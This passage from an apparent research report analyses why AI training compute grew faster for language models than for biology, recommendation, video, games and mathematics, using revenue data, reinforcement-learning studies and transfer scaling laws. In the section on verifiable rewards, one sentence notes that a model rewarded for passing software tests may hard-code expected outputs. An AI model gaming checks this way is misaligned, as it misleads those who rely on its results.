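| Period | Revenue | Compute spending | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
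| 2025 | $4.5 billion | $6.8 billion | $0.66 |
| First quarter of 2026 | About $4.8 billion | About $3.3 billion | $1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.10 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | Nearly $10 billion | $1.70 |

*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, according to the prospectus, Anthropic wants to keep improving the ratio in the last column. The ratio fell in the third quarter, though Josh You's compute figure for that quarter may cover slightly more than the others. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company blamed its operating loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million.

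### Most of the compute isn't for serving customers

A large compute bill doesn't necessarily mean large training runs, because companies also need chips to answer users' questions. Epoch AI separated the two uses for three developers:

| Company | Period | Revenue | R&D compute | Compute for serving users | R&D compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.5 billion | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $0.91 |
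| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $53 million | $142 million | $38 million | $2.70 |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $27 million | $183 million | $9 million | $6.80 |

Anthropic and the two Chinese companies all spent more on R&D compute than on serving users, and the Chinese companies spent several times their revenue on R&D compute. The Chinese figures come from audited share-sale documents. Anthropic's are less certain because they come from press reports of projections made near the end of the year.

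Serving users has since become a smaller part of Anthropic's compute bill. In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Downing (2026) estimates that it made up less than a third of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. Serving therefore cost under $3 billion on revenue of about $16 billion, or at most 18 cents per dollar of sales, compared with 60 cents in 2025. The two estimates may define serving costs differently, but a change this large probably means that each sale now leaves much more money for research.

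Little of that money seems to go into bigger final runs. Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 1e26 FLOP each (Section 4). By the cost formula, a run of that size costs $84 million to $280 million, less than 3% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter. The largest run in Epoch AI's table is xAI's Grok 4. xAI's revenue was running below $1 billion a year in late 2025, and Grok 4 may have cost more than the company earned in a year.

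Commercial success has clearly funded more compute in the language domain as a whole, but companies differ a lot in how much of that compute they put into any one model. If revenue determined the size of the largest run, Anthropic's models would have used far more compute than xAI's. This weakens commercial returns as an explanation for the growth rates in Section 2, which measure only final training runs.

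### Who pays for biology models?

Universities publish most AI models in biology, while companies build nearly all the largest language models. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed were trained with at least 1e25 FLOP, all developed by companies. Thirty were language or multimodal models and the other three generated video. Epoch AI also searched for models of that size in biology, audio generation and games, and found none.

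The largest language runs use more than 100 times as much compute as the largest biology runs. Grok 4, for example, used about 230 times as much as Evo 2. The difference in money is just as large. At the prices above, Evo 2's final run would cost $2 million to $6 million and ESM3's $1 million to $3 million. Epoch AI's earlier estimate for a run of about that size was higher, in the high millions, probably because chip-hours have since become cheaper. A well-funded university group could pay for one such run, though perhaps not for all the experiments leading up to it.

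Universities can also borrow chips. A team led from the Technical University of Munich trained ProtBERT-BFD, the largest protein model of its time, on computers provided by Google and a US national laboratory. The non-profit Arc Institute worked with Nvidia on Evo 2. So several of the largest biology models were trained without anyone expecting to sell them. But they depended on companies donating spare computing power, and it's hard to sustain growth of several-fold a year on donations.

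AI for biology has an obvious commercial payoff in new drugs, but that payoff is slower and less certain than a language model's, which can begin in the week of release. A drug takes around a decade to reach patients, most candidates fail, and the company that runs the trials keeps most of the proceeds.

But money alone wouldn't have made the specialised models much larger. Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, raised $600 million in 2025. A year earlier it had developed AlphaFold 3 with Google DeepMind, using 4.1e22 FLOP, which would cost $35,000 to $115,000 by the formula. Even if the real cost was ten times that, Alphabet could easily have paid for a run a hundred times larger. A shortage of measured structures explains the size of AlphaFold 3's training run much better than a shortage of funds does.

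### The ESM team changes funders

Three kinds of funder have paid for the ESM protein models in turn, which makes the team a useful test case.

Meta initially funded the ESM protein models out of its advertising profits. Its researchers released ESM-2 in July 2022, and Meta disbanded the team the following year as it moved its AI research towards commercial products. Training compute for its language models grew nearly 90-fold, from about 4.3e23 FLOP for OPT-175B in 2022 to 3.8e25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Meta seems to have moved compute to where it expected higher returns. Because it gave the Llama models away, it must have expected to benefit indirectly, through its own products or by weakening competitors.

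Former members of Meta's protein team then founded EvolutionaryScale, which announced $142 million in funding in June 2024. The investors included Amazon and Nvidia's venture arm, and both companies had an interest in selling more computing. Private investors hoping for a return therefore paid for ESM3, announced at the same time, which used 15 times as much compute as Meta's ESM-2.

Training compute didn't keep growing, though. ESM C used far less than ESM3 (Section 3), even though EvolutionaryScale had recently announced its funding. In November 2025 the team joined Biohub, which is funded by Priscilla Chan and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and kept building on ESM C.

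Investor money probably explains the jump in training compute from ESM-2 to ESM3. It can't explain when compute growth for protein language models slowed, because that happened around May 2021, two years before Meta laid off the ESM team.

### Advertising had the money first

Recommendation models pose a harder problem for the commercial explanation. They choose the posts and advertisements that people see on social networks, and they were very profitable long before chatbots were. Meta earned more than $160 billion from advertising in 2024, while OpenAI and Anthropic together ended that year with annualized revenue of $6.5 billion. A model that raised Meta's advertising revenue by 1% would bring in $1.6 billion a year, more than the highest estimate above for the cost of Grok 4's final training run.

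Commercial returns alone don't seem to decide where the compute goes. If they did, recommendation models should have led the growth in training compute for years, and the little that Meta has published suggests they didn't. Meta's *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024) reported that recommendation quality rose as a power law of training compute over three orders of magnitude, up to roughly the scale of GPT-3 and Llama 2, or 3e23 to 8e23 FLOP. The largest language models had by then passed 2e25 FLOP. In November 2025 Meta described GEM, a newer model for choosing advertisements, as trained on thousands of chips at the scale of large language models, but gave no total in FLOP.

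One reason is the cost of serving. A recommendation model has to score many candidate posts within a fraction of a second, for billions of people who pay nothing directly, so a larger model quickly becomes too slow or expensive to use. Chatbot users, by contrast, will wait several seconds for an answer, and many pay for the service.

The measure may also miss much of the compute. Companies keep updating these models on new clicks and purchases as people's interests change, so there may be no single final run to count. Estimating from parameter counts with the 6ND formula would greatly overstate their training compute. Meta's 2024 models had up to 1.5 trillion parameters, but most parameters in models of this kind sit in tables for looking up users and products, which takes very little arithmetic.

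Recommendation may use as much compute as language in total, with hardly any of it appearing in public data. Epoch AI is unsure how Google and Meta divide their chips among their frontier AI labs, cloud customers and other uses of AI. Until Google or Meta publishes the split, recommendation is little more than evidence that a large market doesn't automatically produce large published training runs.

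### Images and video

Image and video generators have paying customers, and they began to attract them at about the same time as chatbots did. Their largest runs have a very different history, though:

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E | OpenAI | January 2021 | 4.7e22 FLOP |
| Parti | Google | June 2022 | 5.1e23 FLOP |
| Movie Gen Video | Meta | October 2024 | 1.6e24 FLOP |

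Training compute grew about 5x a year from DALL-E to Parti, but only 1.7x a year from Parti to Movie Gen. Growth slowed just as the market was opening up, whereas it should have sped up if commercial returns decided where compute goes.

This trend may appear only because developers keep their training compute secret. Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP includes OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3. If Sora, unveiled in February 2024, used 1e25 FLOP, then compute had grown at least 5.6x a year since DALL-E and had not slowed.

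Epoch AI marks all three estimates as speculative. None of the developers published enough to calculate compute, so Epoch AI compared the quality of the videos with Movie Gen's. Sora and Veo 2 looked better, and their developers had plenty of chips. But Epoch AI assumed that Movie Gen used slightly under 1e25 FLOP, about six times the figure in its own table. If the lower figure is right, a model could have used several times as much compute as Movie Gen and still stayed below the threshold. The three models probably used more compute than Movie Gen, but nobody outside the companies can say how much more.

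Image generation is a clearer case. Stable Diffusion 3, a leading image model of 2024, used less than 1e23 FLOP. In mid-2025, Recraft V3 was near the top of the leaderboards, although its developer almost certainly couldn't afford a 1e25 FLOP training run. Large companies have little to gain from a run a hundred times bigger when a small company can already compete with the best.

AI-generated images may also have few noticeable flaws left. Epoch AI found that US adults correctly identified images from early Midjourney models as AI-generated about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025, the figure was 54%, close to guessing. Greater realism therefore has little value left as a selling point, though customers still want generators that follow instructions and draw accurate diagrams. The size of a training run depends on the extra revenue a better model would bring, which can be small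 even in a domain that earns a lot in total.

MiniMax sells both video and language models, so it provides the most direct comparison of revenue and training costs within one company. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run for its video model Hailuo 02 cost about $18 million, or around 40% of the company's spending on final runs in 2025. The Hailuo product brought in 33% of revenue. These shares are close, as expected if a company divides compute according to returns. However, the cost estimate has a wide 90% interval, from $5 million to $51 million. The match also isn't fully independent evidence, because Epoch AI cited the revenue share as a reason to think its estimate plausible.

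### Did revenue come before compute?

For language models, growth in training compute came before large commercial returns. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, and You and Bye describe it as a niche product that earned at most tens of millions of dollars a year. OpenAI's total revenue in 2022 was reportedly $28 million, including the first month of ChatGPT. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 that August, before ChatGPT's release, using an estimated 2.1e25 FLOP, nearly 70 times as much as GPT-3.

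The training compute of the largest runs did not grow faster after ChatGPT's release, even though revenue rose sharply. Measured between release dates, compute grew 4.4x a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 3.9x a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. OpenAI's revenue grew more than 400-fold, from $28 million in 2022 to a run rate of $13 billion in August 2025. Such a small change in the growth rate of training compute would be hard to explain if that rate depended on current revenue.

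Expected revenue does seem to attract funding for compute. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, presumably hoping to earn it back through its cloud business. Lenders have since made similar bets. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan and found that much of it was in place before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had spending commitments of about $895 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at its current rate, although some of the contracts run for up to 20 years.

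Revenue has probably mattered more for sustaining growth than for starting it. A company can spend $5 million on a hunch, but once a training run costs a billion dollars and the related research several billion more, only a company with large sales, or investors who firmly expect them, can keep multiplying its compute. You and Bye describe a loop in which better models earn more revenue, which pays for the compute to train still better models. Language model developers entered that loop after 2022, but protein model developers haven't, and without it they would have struggled to match language's growth even with unlimited data.

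Revenue growth fits this explanation reasonably well. Under Section 4's spending model, the largest language runs grow 5.0x a year if the value of a better model rises about 5.4x a year relative to the price of compute. Computing became 1.4x to 1.75x cheaper per year by the cost estimates above, so value would have to rise 3.1x to 3.9x a year. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.8x a year from the start of 2024 to the start of 2026. The match is partly luck, since most of the measured compute growth came before that revenue.

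### Beliefs and prestige

A rival explanation is that a few laboratories set the early budgets because their leaders believed large models would lead to general AI, or because they wanted to be first to a famous result. On this view, language models got the most compute because those leaders believed in them, and customers came later.

GPT-3 and GPT-4 fit this account, as does AlphaStar, which had no obvious buyer, but the earlier record does not. Commercial and scientific motives were mixed from the start. The largest model of 2016 was GNMT, which Google built to improve Google Translate, a product with hundreds of millions of users.

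Anthropic's motives for spending on compute are still mixed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. He says Anthropic claims it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A company that believes this will spend heavily on research compute even when a smaller model would satisfy its current customers. Anthropic's founders also have unusual freedom to act on their beliefs. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company the founders control will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, and Anthropic must by law weigh investors' financial interests against a wider public benefit.

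Belief in general AI is hard to separate from expected profit because founders who hold it usually also expect the technology to be extremely valuable. Budget documents from 2019 to 2022 would be the most useful evidence. If the people who approved GPT-3 and PaLM had sales forecasts when they made the decision, the commercial explanation would cover the early years too. Belief would be the better explanation if there were no forecasts or they were made afterwards.

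A slowdown in sales would be another test of whether returns or belief guide a company's research compute. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026, after 144% in the second. If growth keeps falling, a company guided by returns should cut its research compute or move it towards whatever still sells, while one guided by belief should maintain it for as long as its investors allow. Anthropic could do so for quite a long time, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September.

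## Does it matter how easily results can be checked?

Easily checked results could raise training compute in two ways. A model can learn from its own attempts if software marks them. Developers can also use the results to reassure funders, even without sales, because a score that keeps rising with compute is a reason to pay for a larger run.

Pretraining already relies on a kind of automatic check. When a language model predicts the next word, the text contains the right answer, and the same is true of a hidden amino acid or a missing patch of a photograph. This check takes almost no effort in any domain that has data, so it can't explain why compute growth differs across domains. But domains do differ in how hard it is to check whether an output is useful, such as whether a program runs, an enzyme works or a robot puts a plate down without breaking it.

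### How checking turns compute into data

A verifiable reward is a training signal from an automatic check, such as a program test or a proof checker. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used such rewards to train a language model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. In outline, each round of training had four steps:

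1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 48 problems, or 768 answers in all, with up to about 14,000 tokens in each.
2. Software checked each answer and gave it a reward.
3. The training program adjusted the model to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.
4. The adjusted model wrote the next batch of answers.

A common way to decide what counts as "better" is to compare each answer with the others to the same problem:

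advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time, and they have to find harder ones as the model improves.

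Nearly all the compute goes to writing the answers and learning from them. One round produces up to 11 million tokens. Writing a token takes about 2N operations and learning from it another 6N (see Section 1), so a round uses up to 7e17 FLOP, while checking 768 answers takes almost none. Extra compute in this study went to repeating the same problems, but the model wrote new answers each time, so the repetition was less wasteful than rereading the same text.

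The method works only if the model already gets some answers right before this training starts. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of being right, 16 attempts include at least one right answer 81% of the time. If the chance is one in a thousand, they do so only 1.6% of the time. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that pretraining on a lot of mathematics and code had already taught the base model to produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then pick out the good ones. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that a lower pretraining loss led to better results from reinforcement learning on a coding model. Automatic checks therefore make a strong pretrained model more valuable but do little for a weak one.

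The check also has to be hard to pass without doing the task. A model rewarded for passing a few software tests may learn to hard-code the expected outputs instead of solving the problem.

### How fast did reinforcement learning grow?

Reinforcement learning for reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, initially used very little compute. In 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* reported that OpenAI had used ten times as much compute on reasoning training for o3 as for o1, which had come out four months earlier. At that pace, compute for reasoning training would grow 1,000x a year, compared with about 4x for the largest training runs overall. Epoch AI expected reasoning training to catch up with the largest runs by 2026, after which its compute could grow no faster than total training compute.

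This is the catch-up described in Section 2, but over about a year. If reasoning training started at 6e23 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, and had to reach 1e26 FLOP, the formula in that section gives 11 months.

| Model | Compute for reinforcement learning | Share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft, 2025) | Under 1e20 FLOP | Under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia, 2025) | About 1e23 FLOP | Under 1% |
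| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | 100,000 chip-hours | 3.75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | About 6e23 FLOP | About 20% |
| Grok 4 (xAI, July 2025) | About 1.7e26 FLOP | About 50% |
| Composer 1.5 (Cursor, February 2026) | Not disclosed | Over 100% |

The two DeepSeek figures are for closely related models but don't fit together well. Khatri and colleagues report 100,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero. On H800 chips, that would deliver only 3.6e23 FLOP even at full 16-bit speed. At the 5–20% utilisation that Epoch AI assumes for reinforcement learning in its cost estimates, the total is between 2e22 and 7e22 FLOP. Even allowing for R1's further training, the higher estimate is probably several times too high. A lower starting figure would have delayed the meeting point by a few months.

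The Grok 4 figure is also a rough calculation. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips, and Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that this stage used ten times as much compute as Grok 3's reinforcement learning. Epoch AI lists total training compute of 3.5e26 FLOP for Grok 3 and 5.0e26 for Grok 4. If both models used the same amount of pretraining compute, Grok 4's reinforcement learning took about 1.7e26 FLOP, or half as much as its pretraining.

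Epoch AI's forecast therefore held up well, though xAI reached the predicted point slightly early. Smaller developers followed. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that the company, which makes a code editor, scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pretrained model and used more compute after pretraining than the pretraining had taken.

But total training compute did not grow faster. Adding a second stage as large as the first doubles the total once, which equals half a year of growth at 4x a year. The largest runs grew 3.9x a year between GPT-4 and Grok 4, slightly slower than before GPT-4 (Section 5). Much of the compute used for the new stage might otherwise have gone to larger pretraining runs. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* attributes 18 months of OpenAI's progress to work on a single base model, GPT-4o, which the company used for o1, o3 and the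 GPT-5 series.

Anthropic also seems to have made large gains without record-breaking training runs. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) lists capability scores of 130, 133 and 140 for three successive Claude Sonnet models with almost the same pretraining loss. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points to a clarification that the figure of under 1e26 FLOP for most of Anthropic's 2026 models includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there thinks the largest Claude models used more.

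FLOP counts understate the cost of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI assumes 15–35% utilisation for pretraining, so at the middle of each range, reinforcement learning takes twice as many chip-hours for the same number of operations. At the chip prices in Section 5, 1e26 FLOP of reinforcement learning would cost between $210 million and $1.7 billion. A company could therefore spend much more on verifiable rewards with only a modest effect on the growth rates in Section 2.

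### How much does the extra compute buy?

Khatri and colleagues ran the best controlled study of this question, using more than 400,000 chip-hours. They held back 1,000 problems from training and measured the share of answers the model got right as training went on. An S-shaped curve fitted the results better than the power laws of Section 4:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of right answers after C units of compute, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling that the share approaches as training continues. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B equal to 1, a model gets 91% of the possible gain at ten times C_mid and 99% at a hundred times, after which more compute adds almost nothing.

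The curve predicted the results of longer runs well. The researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 chip-hours of their largest run and extended it to 100,000, and the model's performance followed the prediction closely. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours also predicted performance at 45,000.

Most changes to the training method affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling, but a few changed the ceiling itself. Calculating the network's final layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61%. A larger model also had a higher ceiling. Some methods that looked best in short runs fell behind in long ones, so a developer who chose a method from a small trial could easily waste a large budget.

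Even with a perfect check, training a given model on a given set of problems benefits from only a limited amount of compute. To make use of more, the developer needs a larger pretrained model or more and harder problems. Epoch AI warned that suitable problems might run short and that it was unclear how well the training would help outside mathematics and coding. xAI partly addressed these concerns by paying for a large data-collection effort that extended its checkable problems to many more fields, which suggests that how easily results can be checked depends partly on what a developer spends.

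Further gains may still be very expensive. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared the gains OpenAI's reasoning models got from more reinforcement learning with those from more compute spent on each answer after training. Matching the gain from 100 times more compute per answer typically took 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Starting from 1e26 FLOP, an increase of that size would require 1e30 FLOP, which would cost trillions of dollars at today's prices. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning compute could grow so rapidly only because it started so low. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data behind this comparison are thin and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. Both points seem fair, but neither suggests that compute could keep growing tenfold every four months.

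### Mathematics, the clearest recent case

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers produced by an AI model. About 45% came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI later withdrew three papers over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

People still have to confirm that the Lean code states the theorem they care about. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

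Reading the statement is usually much less work than reading the proof. The start-up Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics, and the formalisation draws on more than 250,000 lines of code. The definitions a person would need to read to understand the statement take up only about 5,600 of those lines, or 2%. Checking a proof by computer takes little computing power as well. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, but it could be compiled on one machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, a tiny fraction of the hardware in a training cluster.

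Mathematical results can thus be checked easily, both for training and for convincing outsiders. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), by Avigad, Buzzard and other Lean specialists, states that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems", both in ordinary mathematical writing and in Lean. The OpenAI release doesn't show how much of that ability came from Lean checks during training, and more than half of the papers had no Lean code.

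Mathematics has no large training run of its own. The only entry Epoch AI labels as mathematics is DeepMind's AlphaTensor, from October 2022, which treated the search for faster ways to multiply matrices as a game. It used 7.1e20 FLOP, about 700,000 times less than Grok 4. Developers instead trained general language models on checkable mathematics problems, so that compute counts towards language. If easy checking raised compute in the domain being checked, mathematics should have one of the fastest-growing trends in Section 2, but it has no trend there.

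### When a check needs a laboratory or a robot

Physical checks take far longer. Sergey Levine and colleagues at Google reported in 2016 that 6 to 14 robot arms took two months to make about 800,000 attempts to pick up objects, or roughly one attempt per arm per minute if the arms ran around the clock. In biology, the world's laboratories add about 15,000 protein structures a year to the public archive, according to the figures in Section 3.

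Phi-4-reasoning's reinforcement-learning stage, the smallest in the table above, used about 46,000 answers. At a minute per attempt, one robot arm would need a month to make that many attempts. The world's structural biologists would need three years to determine that many structures. DeepSeek-R1's training generated about 2 trillion tokens, or about 200 million answers at 10,000 tokens each. At that rate of one attempt per minute, 100 robot arms would need almost four years to make as many attempts.

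Some laboratory checks are much cheaper because a pooled experiment can measure thousands of variants of one protein at once. But biologists still have to make the DNA, grow the cells and read the results before the model can learn from them and propose the next batch. The largest run by Khatri and colleagues, on the 8-billion-parameter model, had 7,400 rounds. At one week per round, that many rounds would take more than 140 years. A biology developer would have to use far fewer, larger rounds, so the model would learn less from its own mistakes during training.

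Robot developers can replace many physical trials with simulated ones. The drone-racing system Swift, described in a 2023 paper, beat human champions after learning to fly in simulation. Epoch AI estimates that its training used 5.3e16 FLOP, about two million times less than AlphaStar's. Simulation works less well when a robot handles soft or slippery objects, because small errors in the simulated physics can make a grasp fail.

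Slow checking of results holds back biology and robotics, but it mainly limits training after pretraining. Arc Institute trained Evo 2 to predict DNA, which didn't require a laboratory result for each prediction. If Evo 2 also had a reinforcement-learning stage as large as its pretraining, the training compute gap between it and Grok 4 would shrink from about 230-fold to 115-fold.

### Games had perfect checks, and compute still fell

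Games are the strongest evidence against checkability as a general explanation. The rules determine exactly who has won, and a program can play itself as often as the developer can afford. Yet the record for training compute in games stopped rising after AlphaStar, having grown about 20x a year for the six years since DQN, DeepMind's program for Atari games.

| System | Published | What it played | Training compute |
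|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | December 2013 | Atari games | 2.8e15 FLOP |
| AlphaGo Lee | January 2016 | Go | 1.9e21 FLOP |
| AlphaStar | October 2019 | StarCraft II | 1.1e23 FLOP |
| OpenAI Five | December 2019 | Dota 2 | 6.7e22 FLOP |
| GOAT | July 2021 | Many simple games in a simulated 3D world | 2.4e22 FLOP |
| Student of Games | December 2021 | Chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard | 3.7e22 FLOP |
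| DreamerV3 | January 2023 | Many video games, including Minecraft | 2.2e20 FLOP |

Epoch AI's list, which runs to September 2025, has no later games system that used nearly as much training compute as AlphaStar. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because there are few entries and, as Section 2 explained, a change in counting alone probably cut AlphaGo Zero's figure 300-fold. A similar difference in counting could partly explain DreamerV3's very low figure. It is much harder to explain the lack of any larger run for six years that way.

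One reason is that developers had reached their goals. AlphaStar played StarCraft II at the level of the best human players, and OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2. A developer whose system gets a perfect score knows when to stop, and the next project can then aim for the same result with less compute. Carnegie Mellon University's Libratus used 5.5e20 FLOP to beat professionals at two-player poker in 2017. Two years later, Facebook's Pluribus beat professionals at the six-player game with 6.6e16 FLOP, more than 8,000 times less. OpenAI also retrained its Dota 2 system from scratch with a fifth of the compute, and the new version was stronger.

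This can't be the whole explanation, because researchers could have moved to a harder game and kept scaling, as they had in moving from Atari to Go and then to StarCraft II.

Game-playing skills also carried over poorly to other tasks. AlphaStar could only play StarCraft II, while GPT-3 could translate, summarise and answer questions. Researchers tried to make game-playing systems broader. GOAT learned to play many games it hadn't seen, and Student of Games used one method for both board games and poker. In May 2022, DeepMind's Gato went further by using a single network to play Atari, control a robot arm and hold conversations, but it used only 4.0e21 FLOP. None of these systems led to a larger training run, presumably because being good at many games was still worth little outside games.

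Budgets certainly moved to language. DeepMind published Student of Games and its language model Gopher two days apart in December 2021, and Gopher had used 17 times as much compute. OpenAI released GPT-3 about five months after its paper on OpenAI Five, with nearly five times the compute. The timing fits, but it doesn't show why the companies switched. If another large games run had looked as promising as a language model, they could have paid for both, since AlphaStar had cost only around $12 million. The shift in budgets looks more like a result of poor carry-over from games than a separate cause.

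General models have since begun to replace specialised ones in games too. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, from November 2025, uses the Gemini language model to play in 3D worlds. Such systems came too late to explain why compute for games fell after 2019, but they make a return to large games-only training runs less likely. If Epoch AI counted Gemini's pretraining compute towards SIMA 2, as it counts Llama 2's towards the robot model OpenVLA, the recorded compute for games would suddenly appear to catch up with the frontier.

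Poor carry-over from games to other tasks is probably the most important of these reasons. It explains why developers didn't move on to harder games, and why the same training loop became popular again once they could apply it to language models. Writing a program to pass a set of tests has a clear result, as a game does, but it also produces something customers pay for.

### Do good scores bring in money?

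Early game-playing systems give some support to the idea that checkable results attract funding. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, a month after the first DQN paper. AlphaGo's first version, in October 2015, used over 100,000 times as much compute as DQN. Sevilla and colleagues date the start of a separate trend of very large models to AlphaGo and suggest that corporate budgets made the trend possible. Anyone could understand a win at Go, including executives who couldn't have judged a technical paper.

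Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI may fit the same pattern. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, three months after OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 champions. If the victory helped persuade Microsoft, a result in games helped fund compute for language models. But Microsoft had other reasons to invest, including GPT-2, the language model OpenAI announced that February, and nobody outside the two companies can say how much the victory mattered.

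Reasoning models had the same advantage. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* puts the cost of R1's reinforcement learning at about $1 million, so developers could see clear gains on mathematics tests before risking a large budget. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2025 that companies were already working to raise spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. Developers can also use results like those of Khatri and colleagues to stop a run halfway through if its performance is projected to level off at a low level.

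### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Easy checking is neither sufficient nor necessary for growth in training compute. Results in games are easy to check, yet compute for game-playing systems shrank. Results in mathematics are also easy to check, but no large training run has been dedicated to it. OpenAI increased compute nearly 70-fold between GPT-3 and GPT-4, before developers used verifiable rewards on a large scale. Compute for video generators has also grown, although judging whether a video looks good still depends largely on people.

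Easily checked results matter most when a domain also has a strong general model and tasks that people will pay for. Coding has all three, which may be why Cursor was willing to spend more on reinforcement learning than its base model had cost to pretrain. Even in coding, the direct effect on training compute has been small so far. If reinforcement learning has at most doubled the compute used in the largest runs, it explains at most a factor of two, while the gaps between domains range from factors of hundreds to tens of thousands.

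That could change if reinforcement learning outgrows pretraining by a wide margin. A reinforcement learning stage ten times as large as pretraining would raise a run's total compute 11-fold, and developers whose results take weeks to check couldn't match that increase. Policy might also encourage this shift. OpenAI has proposed shared limits based partly on pretraining loss. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan warned in response that limiting only pretraining could lead developers to do more reinforcement learning. The extra compute would then go mostly to tasks that software can check.

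## Do general pretrained models remove the need for separate large runs?

Mathematics doesn't need large training runs of its own because developers can adapt general language models to it. Training compute in other domains may have stopped growing for the same reason. Pretraining teaches a model patterns that many tasks share, such as grammar in text or outlines and textures in pictures, so fine-tuning it for one of them takes less compute and far less data than training a new model from scratch.

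Fine-tuning a general pretrained model can take a small fraction of the compute used to pretrain it. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) describes a classifier that identifies British wildlife in photographs from automatic cameras. The researchers fine-tuned DINOv2, a general vision model from Meta, in about 44 minutes on one graphics card. Even at a sustained 4e14 FLOP/s, the card would have performed only about 1e18 FLOP in that time. Pretraining DINOv2 took 7.4e21 FLOP, about 7,000 times as much. The researchers note that their energy figures leave out pretraining because other developers did the pretraining.

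### How much data does pretraining replace?

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured the substitution at OpenAI. They pretrained language models on ordinary text, fine-tuned them on programs in the Python language, and compared them with models of the same size that had seen only Python. The "effective data transferred", D_T, is the extra Python that a model without pretraining would have needed to reach the same loss. As long as Python was scarce, D_T followed a simple formula:

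D_T = k·(D_F)^α·N^β

D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, in characters, and N is the number of parameters. For pretraining on text, the fitted values were k = 1.9e4, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38. When half the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, k rose to 2.1e5, α fell to 0.096 and β stayed the same.

Take a model with 40 million parameters, pretrained on text, and a developer who has 300,000 characters of Python:

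D_T = 1.9e4 × (3e5)^0.18 × (4e7)^0.38 ≈ 1.9e4 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 1.4e8

Pretraining here is equivalent to about 140 million characters of Python, or 475 times what the developer has. The paper's chart shows a gain of about 1,000 times for this case, so the formula gives only a rough estimate for any single model. The table gives the multiplier for other cases.

| Python available | 40 million parameters, text pretraining | 400 million parameters, text pretraining | 40 million parameters, text and code |
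|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 characters | 475x | 1,140x | 1,820x |
| 3 million characters | 72x | 172x | 227x |
| 30 million characters | 11x | 26x | 28x |

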